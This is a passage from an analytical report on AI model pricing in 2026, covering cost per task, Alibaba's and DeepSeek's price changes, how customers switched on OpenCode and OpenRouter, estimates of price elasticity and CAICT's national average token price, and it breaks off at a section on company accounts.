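Moonshot cut its output price from $15 per million tokens for Kimi K3 in July to $10 for K3.1 Pro in October. K3 cost $0.94 per task in July and K3.1 Pro costs $2.11, but the tests changed in between, so these figures can't show whether the same task now costs more or less. K3.1 Pro would have to use 50% more output tokens than K3 to cancel out the price cut. It used 150 million output tokens on the index, compared with a median of 87 million for similarly priced models.

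Using fewer tokens doesn't always lower the bill. K3 needed 21% fewer output tokens than its predecessor, K2.6, on the same tests, but Moonshot charged almost four times as much per token, so the output cost about three times as much.

Relative cost also depends on the type of task. Across the whole index in July, K3 cost about half as much per task as Claude Opus 4.8. But Artificial Analysis (2026) found that on long office tasks, K3 cost more than Opus 4.8 and took about two and a half times as long as Claude Fable 5.

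The price per token can understate how much a cheaper model saves. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5 per input and output token, but Opus costs 2.8 times as much per task, according to *키미 K3.1 프로, 오푸스 5.5보다 작업당 비용 2.8배 저렴* (송, 2026). That puts Opus at about $5.90 per task, and it probably used more tokens than Kimi. K3.1 Pro scored 55, two points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Alibaba's flagship is a more extreme case of a model with a moderate token price and a high bill. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 Max (0902)* lists the September version at $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. Its cost per task was $10.03 on a newer version of the index, 5.0.2. The model read 14.6 billion tokens during the tests and generated 151 million, or about 97 tokens of input for every token of output. Even if all the input had come from the cache, it would have cost about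 four times as much as the output. The model scored 34, compared with a median of 44 for similarly priced models, and took 43 minutes per task, compared with a median of 12.

### Alibaba's benchmark claims

Alibaba's evidence that Qwen3.8-Flash outperforms Claude Opus 4.6 includes its leads on five tests, as 紫牛新闻 reported them:

| Test | What the model does | Claimed lead over Opus 4.6, in points |
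|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Fixes software as an agent | 9.1 |
| JobBench | Professional work tasks | nearly 20 |
| AndroidWorld | Operates a phone | 22.5 |
| MathVision | Solves math problems from images | 25.1 |
| ERQA | Reasons about the physical world for robots | 31.5 |

The three largest leads are on tests that involve images or a phone screen. The 9.1-point lead is more relevant to a customer who wants a coding agent. Alibaba said its model beat DeepSeek's V4-Flash on two agent tests, CoWorkBench and Toolathlon Verified, but gave no margins.

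Alibaba chose these tests and ran its own model on them, so independent results are better evidence. Those results support Alibaba's claim about V4-Flash. On GDPval-AA, a test of professional work with chess-style ratings, Flash-Next scored 1647 and the July version of V4-Flash scored 1559. On the usual chess scale, that gap means Flash-Next would win about 62% of direct comparisons. Flash-Next also did better, with −10 to V4-Flash's −16, on a factual test that subtracts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. Negative scores mean that both models gave more wrong answers than right ones.

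Alibaba's lead over DeepSeek lasted about two weeks, until V4.1 Flash came out. It beat Flash-Next on seven of the ten tests in the index, though most of the gaps were small. The widest was on AutomationBench-AA, the business software test, where DeepSeek's model scored 69% and Qwen's 56%. If each attempt at those tasks cost the same as the index average, a completed task would cost 39 cents with DeepSeek's model at peak prices and 66 cents with Qwen's.

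The claim about Claude is harder to check because Artificial Analysis compared Flash-Next with Sonnet 5 instead of Opus 4.6. Flash-Next did better on seven of the ten tests. Its leads on agent tasks were large, such as 25% against 5% on Terminal-Bench, a coding test. It did worse on scientific programming, physics and factual reliability. These results make it plausible that Alibaba's cheap model can match an expensive Claude model on agent tasks, though not on everything. Flash-Next also generated nearly two and a half times as much output as Sonnet 5, which was not set to its maximum reasoning effort.

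量子位's *实测比DeepSeek便宜的Qwen 3.8 Flash，卷飞了* describes testing the model on everyday work. Given a document of nearly 10,000 characters about a camera, the model wrote posts for four social networks in under two minutes. It then turned an equally long meeting transcript, full of small talk and misheard words, into a summary, a table of tasks and an email in under four minutes. 量子位 found no errors in the conclusions or the table.

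The posts were supposed to cost no more than 1 yuan, which was a generous limit because 1 yuan pays for 370,000 tokens of output. The trials show the kind of work the model can do, but they are too few to estimate how often it succeeds. A model that succeeded only half the time would pass two trials in a row one time in four. Alibaba claims that the standard mode of its office product, which uses Qwen3.8-Flash, can complete 95% of everyday office tasks. Supporting that claim would take far more evidence, and the report in 紫牛新闻 doesn't define those tasks.

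### Falling costs without a price war

The cost of a given level of ability is falling across the industry. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year, equivalent to 19% a month. In November, Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall score of GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. Astra had come out less than three months earlier, and at Epoch AI's rate the cost of matching its score would have fallen by less than half in that time.

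Companies can lower prices this way without trying to undercut anyone. When OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% in July, it credited efficiency gains, including code that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimized, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*. A week earlier, Google had released Gemini 3.6 Flash, which scored the same on the index as the model it replaced but cost $0.50 per task instead of $0.59.

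Competition still affects how much of a saving reaches customers, since a provider without rivals could leave its price unchanged and earn more. US companies face rivals at home as well as in China. On 9 November, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Meta's Muse Ember matched Claude Haiku 5.5's score of 36 at a third of the cost per task.

Qwen3.8-Flash's launch price could therefore reflect cheaper technology, competition or both. Alibaba cut the input price by 20% overnight, about as much as Epoch AI's trend would produce in a month.

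## How customers responded when prices changed

A price cut wins customers only if they can switch and think it worth the trouble. On 17 August 2026, DeepSeek raised the price of V4-Flash without changing the model, creating something close to a natural experiment. Three days later, Zhipu began giving away a rival model under the name Ox Alpha. Use of V4-Flash fell sharply, probably in part because of the price increase. But free offers, new models and subscription allowances seem to have shifted at least as much usage as list prices did.

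Most of the public evidence comes from three American platforms that sell access to many companies' models. OpenCode is a coding tool with a small, selected range of models. OpenRouter is a general gateway with a much larger range (吕, 2026, *DeepSeek模型单日吞下8万亿Token，OpenAI打折追赶*). Vercel runs a similar gateway for software developers.

### DeepSeek's August on OpenCode

Daily use of V4-Flash on OpenCode reportedly grew from about 3 trillion to 18 trillion tokens in two weeks, then fell to less than half that peak after the price increase. OpenCode's own statements support the general pattern but suggest a higher starting point. In early August, OpenCode said that V4-Flash had processed 8 trillion tokens in a single day. According to 吕, 5 trillion of these came from free trials and developers paid for the other 3 trillion. If the reported 3 trillion covers only paid use and the 18 trillion includes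 free use, total daily use little more than doubled, from 8 trillion to 18 trillion tokens, instead of growing sixfold.

The later fall is easier to confirm. OpenCode's daily count for all DeepSeek models combined had dropped to 4.8 trillion tokens by 31 August. The table adds these daily counts to the August figures, which cover only V4-Flash.

| Date | Tokens a day on OpenCode | What had changed |
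|---|---|---|
| 1 August | 8 trillion | Official V4-Flash released the day before |
| Mid-August (reported peak) | 18 trillion | No change in price |
| 31 August | 4.8 trillion | Price increase two weeks earlier |
| 9 September | 3.7 trillion | Last day before V4.1 Flash |
| 16 September | 11 trillion | New model, lower price, larger allowance |
| 25 September | 6.4 trillion | Larger allowance had expired on 20 September |
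| 20 October | 20 trillion | Updated model, same price |

Two of the largest increases in usage happened without any price cut. When the official V4-Flash came out, OpenCode's chief executive said its use had risen 30% in a day, as had new subscriptions to OpenCode Go, the company's monthly plan. In October, DeepSeek's token volume doubled between the 12th and the 20th at unchanged prices, and about half of that growth came before the updated model arrived on the 17th.

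### A rough estimate of price sensitivity

Economists measure how strongly customers react to a price with the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in the quantity bought for each 1% change in price. At an elasticity of −1, a 1% higher price reduces sales by about 1% and leaves revenue roughly unchanged. Closer to zero, a price increase raises revenue. Beyond −1, it lowers revenue. For changes as large as DeepSeek's, logarithms give a more consistent answer than percentages:

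elasticity = ln(new quantity ÷ old quantity) ÷ ln(new price ÷ old price).

The price increase depended on the time of day. After 17 August, the agent job described earlier, with 90% of its input cached, cost 1.9 times as much on V4-Flash off-peak and 3.9 times as much at peak. Rai (2026), in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*, put the peak increase at more than four times, which is correct for output. The quantity is also uncertain, so the table uses two possible falls from 18 trillion, one to 9 trillion and the other to 4.8 trillion, the figure for 31 August.

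| Fall in tokens a day | If customers paid off-peak prices | If customers paid peak prices |
|---|---|---|
| From 18 to 9 trillion | −1.1 | −0.5 |
| From 18 to 4.8 trillion | −2.0 | −1.0 |

The price elasticity of demand is between −0.5 and −2, assuming that customers paid DeepSeek's API prices, their mix of tokens stayed the same, nothing else affected demand and the peak was a normal level of use. If the fall in use is measured from the 8 trillion tokens of 1 August instead of from the peak, it is only 40%, and the elasticity is between −0.4 and −0.8.

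None of these assumptions holds well. Many OpenCode customers pay $10 a month for OpenCode Go rather than paying by the token. The subscription gives them an allowance for each model, measured in dollars at API prices. When DeepSeek raised its prices, OpenCode cut the monthly allowance for V4-Flash from $60 to $30 within hours and restored it the next day after complaints, according to Haimaker, which also resells model access.

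Even the restored allowance covered only a quarter to a half as many tokens as before. Subscribers who always used their full allowance had to cut their usage by the same factor that the price per token rose, which is an elasticity of −1 regardless of how much they wanted to use. Subscribers who never reached the limit had no financial reason to cut back, and several users in the discussions Haimaker followed said they struggled to use up even the reduced allowance.

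DeepSeek had also warned customers of a "significant" price increase beforehand, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek to Raise Prices as OpenAI Offers Latest Cut Amid Industry Shift*. Some developers may have rushed to finish large jobs at the old price, which would have raised the peak and deepened the fall after it.

Some of the drop may be normal for these platforms. On OpenRouter, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 lost 52% of its weekly volume around the start of August and fell from first place to second. Wallstreetcn's *Over 7 Trillion! DeepSeek V4 Flash Tops Global Weekly Usage* (2026) attributes this to fading enthusiasm and doesn't mention a price increase. V4-Flash could also have lost a good part of its August peak at the old price.

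### The free rival

The most serious complication is Ox Alpha, which Zhipu offered free on both OpenCode and OpenRouter to collect feedback. It topped OpenRouter's ranking on its first day and broke the record for tokens processed in a day, according to 智东西. It reportedly processed 44 trillion tokens over six days, or 7.3 trillion a day. If all those tokens would otherwise have gone to V4-Flash on OpenCode, Ox Alpha would account for about four fifths of a fall from 18 to 9 trillion tokens a day.

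The true share must be smaller. Part of Ox Alpha's volume was on OpenRouter, and a free model attracts work that nobody would pay for. DeepSeek's volume also kept falling after Zhipu revealed on 26 August that Ox Alpha was GLM-5.3-Flash and began charging for it. By 6 September, DeepSeek's volume on OpenCode was down to 3.1 trillion tokens a day.

Most of Ox Alpha's users also left once they had to pay. GLM-5.3-Flash processed 603 billion tokens on OpenCode on 10 September, according to OpenCode's *Model Data* (2026), less than a tenth of Ox Alpha's daily average across the two platforms. Nobody can calculate an elasticity from a starting price of zero, because the percentage increase is infinite. But the drop suggests that record usage during a free trial is a poor guide to how much a model will sell.

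Switching is easy because a developer can usually choose another model from a menu and continue the same project. In early November, 73% of V4.1 Flash's weekly users on OpenCode returned the following week, compared with 62% of GLM-5.3-Flash's. Daily users of Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Contributor fell from 34,000 to 11,000 between 16 and 17 October.

Automated work seems to move between models faster than chat users do. OpenRouter's *DeepSeek V4 Is Earning Agentic Token Share* reports that V4-Flash had become the main DeepSeek model for agents by the end of May, a month after its release, while people chatting with DeepSeek's models mostly stayed with the older V3.2. An agent's developer can redirect trillions of tokens by changing one setting. A price change therefore probably has a larger and quicker effect on OpenCode, where nearly all the work is coding, than on an office where staff are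 used to one chatbot.

DeepSeek's customers could also switch to another supplier of the same model, because its weights are open. Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* lists immediate processing at $0.09 for input, $0.18 for output and $0.02 for cached input. The 90% job would cost 3.6 cents there, compared with 6.1 cents at DeepSeek's new off-peak prices and 12.3 cents at peak. If a platform sent requests to a host like this, the count of DeepSeek tokens would stay the same, but DeepSeek would lose the sale.

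### What happened when prices fell

DeepSeek's price cut in September appeared to have an even larger effect. V4.1 Flash replaced V4-Flash on 10 September and made agent jobs 24% to 29% cheaper off-peak. DeepSeek's volume on OpenCode tripled between Wednesday 9 September and the following Wednesday. If the price cut caused all of that increase, the price elasticity of demand was between −3 and −4.

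Price can't explain all of this growth. The new model was better, and OpenCode had temporarily given subscribers a $60 allowance for it instead of the standard $15, according to DoNews' *OpenCode 将 DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 额度永久提升至60美元*, an automatically written news item. Daily users rose by 47%, but the average user's token use doubled, as one would expect if subscribers had four times as much to spend.

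The temporary allowance expired on 20 September. By Friday 25 September, DeepSeek's volume had fallen 42% from the previous Friday, although DeepSeek had not raised its prices. OpenCode restored the $60 allowance that day, this time permanently. The smaller allowance could explain the fall, but 25 September was also a public holiday in China, Xiaomi had just released MiMo-V2.6-Flash, and on 24 September the combined volume of the models outside OpenCode's main list nearly doubled, from 6 to 11 trillion tokens. OpenCode's total volume was higher that week than the week before, which means many developers had switched models rather than worked less.

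By late autumn, OpenCode was offering subscribers monthly allowances of $100 each for the updated V4.1 Flash and Tencent's new Hy4 Flash, and unlimited use of some promotional models. How OpenCode sets these allowances matters more to its subscribers than a change of a few tenths of a yuan in a provider's prices.

OpenAI provided a better test at the end of July, when it cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% without changing the model. A few days later, Luna's weekly volume on OpenRouter was up 738%, to 2.99 trillion tokens, according to Wallstreetcn. A price one fifth as high and a volume 8.4 times as large imply a price elasticity of −1.3. Luna was three weeks old and might have grown anyway, so the real figure is probably closer to zero.

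For Luna itself, the OpenRouter figures don't support Yicai Global's claim that the cut had failed to stop OpenAI losing developers to cheaper Chinese models. If customers' mix of tokens stayed the same, they spent about 68% more on Luna than the week before. To earn that extra money, OpenAI had to process more than eight times as many tokens. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was betting that volume would make up for thin margins, according to Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026). With an elasticity of −1.3, that works only if each additional token costs very little to serve.

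### Estimates from larger samples

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin, Tadelis and colleagues, 2025) used better data, from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud, and estimated a short-run price elasticity just above one in size. That is close to the Luna estimate and within the August range for DeepSeek, though the DeepSeek range is so wide that the match is only modest confirmation.

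A study of 100 trillion tokens by OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z found much weaker price sensitivity. Price elasticity was surprisingly low, according to PaperAgent's summary, *What 1,000 Trillion Tokens Reveal About the Rise of Open‑Source LLMs*, whose title overstates the size of the study tenfold. The two findings are compatible because the a16z study compared cheap models with expensive ones. Expensive models tend to be better, so customers who pay for quality make demand look insensitive to price. Studying how demand responds when a single model's price changes largely avoids this problem.

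Both kinds of estimate describe demand for particular models, which is more sensitive to price than demand for AI as a whole. When Luna became cheaper, some of its added usage came from rivals. If every provider cut its price by 80%, none would gain customers from the others, and any growth would have to come from customers finding more work for the models. Providers in a price war may therefore each expect more new business than they can all get.

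### Qwen3.8-Flash in the rankings

The evidence on customer responses barely covers Qwen3.8-Flash. OpenCode's list of the 18 most used models on 4 November included no Qwen model. The last model on the list had processed 394 billion tokens in a week, so if OpenCode offered Qwen3.8-Flash, its volume was at most 0.3% of V4.1 Flash's 130 trillion. OpenCode's *DeepSeek V4 Flash Vision Exp*, from late November, also showed no Qwen model in its top ten, although the tenth model had processed only 1.1 trillion tokens.

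Alibaba's models had been minor on the platform before the launch too. In the week to 27 August, older Qwen models ranked between 19th and 28th each processed 17 to 181 billion tokens, according to OpenCode's *deepseek-v4-flash-dsv4-flash-final-rnaovd* (2026). It was too early to measure use of the new model, which had been on sale for a day.

Price may partly explain this apparent failure, even though Alibaba's model has lower list prices than DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash can be cheaper off-peak for coding agents, whose input is mostly cached. It was also faster and did better on most independent tests, so even OpenCode customers who studied prices closely had little reason to choose Alibaba's model.

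The rankings can't show whether Alibaba's price cut on 27 August brought in customers. The model had been on sale at the old price for less than a day, so there is no earlier period to compare with. And most of the people likely to notice a price in yuan buy directly from Alibaba, so the rankings don't count their usage.

### Tokens compared with money

A provider's models can process most of the tokens on a platform and still earn little revenue. In September, DeepSeek's models processed 58% of all tokens on Vercel's gateway but accounted for only 6.6% of customer spending there, according to 钛媒体. Tokens from other providers cost, on average, nearly 20 times as much as DeepSeek's.

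The gap partly reflects the kind of tokens involved. Agents send mostly cached input, which DeepSeek sells very cheaply, and the platforms count a cached token the same as a newly generated one. Token share is therefore a poor measure of what customers think a model is worth. A customer could use DeepSeek for nine tenths of a project's tokens and still spend most of the budget on a few difficult steps with Claude or GPT.

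Moonshot, by contrast, launched Kimi K3 in July at almost four times the price of its predecessor. The company's annualized revenue, a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, grew from $300 million in June to nearly $1 billion in September. 钛媒体, which takes these figures from other media, also reports that Moonshot is aiming for $2 billion by year-end. In early August, K3 ranked only twelfth on OpenRouter by token usage.

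At almost four times the price, Moonshot could have earned 3.3 times its June revenue without selling more tokens. If all of its revenue had come from API tokens and every customer had moved to K3, it would have sold about a sixth fewer tokens than in June. But some of the revenue probably came from subscriptions, and some customers stayed on older models.

Moonshot changed Kimi's model and price together, and K3 could do work that its predecessor couldn't, so Kimi's growth doesn't show that customers ignore prices. It suggests that customers who need a capable model will pay for one, even from a Chinese provider with cheap rivals at home. Alibaba can't count on customers to pay more for Qwen3.8-Flash, because those who want a cheap model can choose among several that do similar work.

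### American companies

Many of the customers behind these figures are American. OpenRouter's chief operating officer, Chris Clark, said Chinese models were "disproportionately represented in agent workflows run by US companies" (Yang, 2026, *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*). In June, large US companies were limiting their employees' use of AI or steering them towards cheaper models, Hwang reported in DigitalToday. Smaller firms can act sooner, and VentureBeat's *How DeepSeek's radical architecture is shattering Silicon Valley's token moat* describes companies without lengthy security reviews adopting DeepSeek to save 75% on infrastructure.

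On 20 November, the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that startups and large companies alike were adopting Chinese models with downloadable weights because the models are cheap, effective and easy to customize. They gave Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). These examples are good evidence that respectable companies use the models, but they don't show how much work the models do or how much money the companies save.

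The chairs consider the trend a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models as an alternative.

Developers on OpenCode change models in a day because they pick from a menu and have invested almost nothing in any one model. A company that has downloaded the weights, trained them further on its own data and built a product around them would have to repeat much of that work to switch, so an estimate of years is plausible. Such a company is also much less sensitive to API prices, because it pays for chips instead of tokens. If Alibaba raised the price of Qwen3.8-Flash, a US company running Flash-Next on its own servers would not pay more.

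A ban on federal contract work would prevent customers who might otherwise have chosen on price from using the Chinese model, so small price differences would no longer matter to them.

### Customers outside the rankings

The platforms cover a small and unusual part of the market. According to Yang, OpenRouter handled about 3 trillion tokens a day in the spring, equal to roughly 2% of China's reported national volume, and Chinese models accounted for only about 1 trillion of them. Many users of those models were developers outside China. The rankings also leave out companies that run models on their own machines, a group Yang describes as growing fast in China.

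Even DeepSeek, which dominates OpenCode, has far more usage elsewhere. DeepSeek reported about 92 trillion tokens a day on its own API as of 4 November, according to Amplifying's *DeepSeek Harness*. V4.1 Flash processed 27 trillion tokens on OpenCode on 3 November.

The omission is more serious for Alibaba, because its most important customers are probably companies that already rent its cloud servers and call its models through Model Studio. Many will have had lawyers and security staff approve the service, and some will have negotiated discounts. They have more to lose from switching than a developer with a $10 subscription, so an overnight cut of 0.2 yuan may have changed little for them in the first weeks. The cut could matter more when a contract comes up for renewal, or when a company decides where to run a new product that will use billions of tokens a day.

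## Average prices across the Chinese market

The platform rankings leave out most Chinese customers. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, published a national average price on 23 October 2026. Its normalized average for Chinese models rose 98%, from 6.8 yuan in the second half of 2025 to 13.46 yuan so far in 2026, according to 第一财经's *中国信通院：2026年词元服务价格明显回升* (2026). The average for typical foreign models released in 2026 was about 117.8 yuan. These prices are presumably per million tokens, but news reports give only the amounts in yuan.

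The doubling in average price is weaker evidence against a price war than it looks, because the average reflects the models on offer rather than what customers paid, and those models changed a great deal within a year.

### What the average measures

CAICT converts each provider's billing scheme to a common basis, according to 澎湃新闻's *信通院报告：大模型价格回升明显，词元价格翻倍* (2026). The press coverage doesn't give the formula, which would have to specify the relative weights of input and output, whether cached input counts, and which price to use for a model that charges more at peak hours or for long requests. These choices could change the result severalfold, since Kimi K3's output cost about five times as much as its input.

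CAICT calculates its average from models' prices at release, according to 钛媒体, which warns that this is not the average price users pay. By that method, neither Alibaba's cut of 27 August nor DeepSeek's increase of 17 August would count, because both applied to models already on sale. Yet 钛媒体 says DeepSeek's peak prices helped raise the average. Either the average includes some later changes or 钛媒体's explanation is partly wrong.

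Prices can differ greatly depending on the date chosen. DeepSeek released the official version of V4-Pro in August at a quarter of the preview's April list price.

The coverage also doesn't list the models in the average. CAICT's monitoring platform tracks more than a hundred model services on over 30 Chinese and foreign platforms, according to 经济参考报's *全国首个Token服务性能监测平台发布* (2026), but the October study may have used far fewer. In that study, 47.8% of the monitored models could handle a million tokens of context and 95.7% could handle at least 200,000. The smallest sample that gives both percentages is 23 models, though any multiple of 23 would also fit. In a sample of 23, one very expensive model can noticeably move the average.

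CAICT seems to have compared two largely different sets of models. The share with at least 200,000 tokens of context rose by more than 76 percentage points from the end of 2025, so it must have started below 20%, and developers rarely extend a model's context after release.

The newer models also generate text faster. Chinese models averaged 78 tokens a second in August, about twice the 2025 average, but users waited 1.26 seconds for the first token, up from 0.78. CAICT attributes the longer wait partly to larger models and longer contexts. Customers were getting a different product in 2026, and the average price does not appear to be adjusted for that.

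### How an average can double while models get cheaper

A simple average gives every model the same weight, regardless of how much people use it. The example below is an invented market with three models in 2025. In 2026, each costs 1 yuan less, and a provider launches an expensive flagship. Prices are in yuan per million tokens.

| Invented model | 2025 price | Share of tokens | 2026 price | Share of tokens |
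|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 2 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| Mid-range model | 4 | 40% | 3 | 40% |
| Flagship | 15 | 10% | 14 | 8% |
| New flagship | not on sale | | 38 | 2% |
| Simple average | 7 | | 14 | |
| Average weighted by use | 4.10 | | 3.58 | |

The simple average price doubles even though no model's price has risen. The average weighted by use falls by 13% because few customers buy the new flagship.

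The real market resembles this example in that Kimi K3 arrived in July, with output at 100 yuan, and CAICT's monitoring data run from January to August. 钛媒体 places the rise in the first half of the year, which would exclude K3, but 每日经济新闻's *中国信通院：2026年词元服务价格明显回升* (2026) describes the new average as covering the year so far. Unlike in the example, several providers also raised the prices of existing models. The published figures are not enough to separate those increases from the effect of the change in the sample.

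CAICT could measure average prices by following the same models from month to month and weighting each model's price by the number of tokens customers buy. Its platform already checks services every day, but CAICT would need usage figures from the providers.

The average is high enough to suggest that CAICT doesn't currently weight it by use. China processed about 500 trillion tokens a day in June. At 13.46 yuan per million, those would have cost 6.7 billion yuan a day, roughly what DeepSeek earns in a year. Some of the tokens were surely free or processed by companies for themselves, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

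DeepSeek's annualized revenue has passed $1 billion, according to media reports cited by 钛媒体, and the company reported about 92 trillion tokens a day on its API in early November. That works out to revenue of roughly 0.2 yuan per million tokens, less than a sixtieth of CAICT's average of 13.46 yuan. DeepSeek is unusually cheap and most agent input comes from the cache, so other providers probably earn more per token. Still, a customer who budgets for an agent using CAICT's average could overestimate the cost by a factor of ten or more.

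Public subsidies, which release prices don't reflect, can lower the bill further. In July, Beijing said it would let small companies use service vouchers for more token products, and in October Nanjing promised vouchers covering part of what some AI companies, universities and research institutes spend on tokens, according to 证券日报's *词元涨价之后 谁在为AI付费？* (2026).

### Where Qwen3.8-Flash stands

Without CAICT's formula, nobody can calculate exactly how far Qwen3.8-Flash is below the average. But a weighted average of a model's token prices can't exceed the highest of them, which for Qwen3.8-Flash was 3 yuan for output at launch. Its price was therefore less than a quarter of the 13.46 yuan average under any such formula. If CAICT instead adds the input and output prices, the total is 4 yuan, or about 30% of the average.

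Comparing CAICT's figure with Artificial Analysis' prices would exaggerate the gap between Flash-Next and the typical Chinese model, because most of the tokens in Artificial Analysis' mix are cached input, which CAICT may not count at all. Artificial Analysis' *Alibaba Cloud* lists Flash-Next as the cheapest of Alibaba's 28 models, at an average of $0.09 (0.6 yuan) per million tokens, and CAICT's figure is 22 times as high.

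The foreign average is 117.8 yuan (about $17), nearly nine times the Chinese one. 证券日报 treats the difference as proof that Chinese models offer much better value, but CAICT's "typical" foreign models must include a good many flagships. On a weighted average, a model would need an output price above $17 to reach the foreign figure, and in August output prices for the cheap American models ranged from $1.20 to $5.

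The previous study may have had the same bias. besthub.dev's *2025 Large Model Service Performance Report* describes what appears to be the 2025 edition, which covered 38 Chinese services but only four foreign ones. The report names GPT and Claude as the foreign models. If CAICT kept a similar sample, it compared a broad range of Chinese models with a few well-known American ones.

By August, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna was cheaper than the Chinese average of 13.46 yuan. After a price cut in July, its output cost 8.2 yuan and its input cost less, so any mix of the two was below that average. An average based on release prices would not have reflected the cut.

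CAICT also reported that foreign prices had risen markedly in 2026, but the coverage gives no foreign average for 2025, so the size of the increase is unknown.

### From 140 trillion to 500 trillion tokens a day

China processed 500 trillion tokens a day in June, nearly four times the December figure, according to 凤凰网's *一天烧掉500万亿词元，价格还涨了近一倍* (2026). Liu Liehong, head of the National Data Administration, put daily use at 100 trillion at the end of 2025 and more than 140 trillion by March, according to 网易's *Token中文名定了:词元* (2026). *Tokens Are Becoming New Standard to Measure Tech Firm’s Competitiveness* (Liu, Zheng et al.) traces the March figure to the China Development Forum on 23 March.

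If both figures measure the same thing, use grew by about 12% a month from December to March and then by 53% a month until June. That acceleration is possible because DeepSeek released its V4 models in April and agents were spreading. Zhang Yao, founder of the data-trading website 数据交易网, told 证券日报 that an agent can use 10 to 100 times as many tokens on a task as an ordinary chat.

A difference in what the two bodies counted probably explains part of the jump. "Nearly four times" implies slightly more than 125 trillion tokens a day in December, a quarter above the official figure. Steady growth from there to 500 trillion would put March at about 250 trillion, well above 140. (证券日报 instead reports growth *of* nearly four times, which would mean a December figure just over 100 trillion and match the official one. But 澎湃新闻 and 凤凰网 both give the smaller multiple.)

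CAICT seems to accept the March figure, since its deputy head, Wei Liang, was still citing it in a television program previewed in July, according to TechNode. The institute also publishes a much narrower count, which covers only companies' use of public clouds. It forecast about 2,000 trillion tokens for the first quarter, according to 经济参考报. That is about 22 trillion a day, less than a sixth of the national daily total for March. Consumer chatbots and companies' use of their own servers could account for much of the rest.

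An outside estimate suggests that 500 trillion is at the high end. 艾媒咨询's *2026年中国词元经济产业链全景分析报告* (2026) forecast 111,800 trillion tokens for all of 2026. Even without growth from 500 trillion a day, July to December would account for 92,000 trillion, leaving an average of only 109 trillion a day for the first half, which is below the official March figure. Either the forecast is too low or it covers fewer kinds of use.

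Usage grew very quickly by all these measures. The nearly fourfold rise from December is the most reliable figure because its start and end values both come from CAICT. It doesn't rule out that higher prices reduced demand, since the price average leaves out what customers paid and most of the growth may have been in cheap cached input.

### Has the price war ended?

凤凰网 took the higher average as a sign that the two-year price war was over. According to news reports, CAICT said more cautiously that prices rose after two years of price war.

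The best case that the price war is ending rests on three points other than average prices: Moonshot's revenue grew after it raised its price, most of October's launches left prices unchanged, and 钛媒体 argues that providers now compete on the cost of a finished task. MiniMax, for instance, says agent work costs 70% less on M3.1 Flash than on its previous model. In a test that 钛媒体 describes, M3.1 Flash finished a development task in about 55 minutes and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash in about 121, using different coding tools. Each run cost about 6.5 yuan. A customer in a hurry would choose MiniMax, and a lower token price from DeepSeek would do little to change that.

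Chen Xiaohua, who heads a research institute at a Chinese telecoms association, told 证券日报 that the customers have changed too. In 2024 and 2025, many were individuals and small developers trying the models out. Now the paying customers are mainly companies that have built AI into their operations, and the newspaper reports that they care more about reliability than price. This is plausible for a bank's customer service, but less so for coding agents. The price per token matters more when a job uses 100 times as many tokens, and developers on OpenCode left Ox Alpha in large numbers when it stopped being free.

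钛媒体 also overstates one cost reduction. It says DeepSeek's cost per task fell from $0.40 to $0.26 with the October update, but the September version had already cost $0.27 in independent tests.

刘 wrote in September that the price war was continuing. The evidence for this is the two Flash launches on 26 August, Alibaba's price cut the next day and DeepSeek's cheaper model two weeks later. The companies would have had little reason to do any of this if they no longer cared about undercutting each other.

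证券日报 reports that flagship models drove the increase while light models did not rise in step, so the two sides may be describing different tiers. That explanation fits the first seven months of 2026 reasonably well, apart from Alibaba's expensive Flash model in April. It fits the following months badly, as shown by the output prices of each provider's newest models, in yuan per million tokens.

| Provider and tier | July or August | November |
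|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Flash | 2 | 4 off-peak, 8 peak |
| Alibaba, Flash, requests up to 256,000 tokens | 0.8 to 2.4 | 2.7 |
| Moonshot, flagship | 100 | 68 |
| Alibaba, flagship | 36 | 30 |

The two flagship prices fell, while the Flash prices rose. These four product lines cover only part of the market. The newer models are also generally better, so customers may still get more for their money.

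The August launches were a price war in that providers undercut each other within hours. DeepSeek's price increase earlier that month had given Alibaba and Zhipu room to do so. Although the three companies competed hard for business that autumn, none of their new Flash models had a list price for output as low as the 2 yuan that developers using V4-Flash since July had been paying.

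## Company accounts and the question of selling below cost

Providers that undercut each other within hours may be passing on savings or selling at a loss. Two of Alibaba's competitors, MiniMax and Zhipu, trade on the Hong Kong stock exchange and have to publish their costs. In the first half of 2026, both earned more from customers than they spent on serving them, but each lost about 2 billion yuan because its research cost more than twice its revenue.

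### Serving cost and total cost

Serving one more request takes chip time, memory and electricity. A provider also pays for research, training runs, salaries and marketing, which cost the same whether or not that request arrives. So

profit = (price − serving cost) × tokens sold − research and other fixed costs.

Suppose a provider charges 1 yuan per million tokens, spends 0.8 yuan on serving them and has fixed costs of 2 billion yuan every six months. It earns 0.2 yuan per million tokens and breaks even at about 55 trillion tokens a day. Below that volume it loses money overall, but it would lose more by turning customers away. If it charged 0.7 yuan, every extra customer would add to the loss.

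Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of sales, is the closest figure in company accounts to the profit on a request. It is only a rough guide, because it averages over everything a company sells and may reflect the cost of idle chips.

### MiniMax and Zhipu

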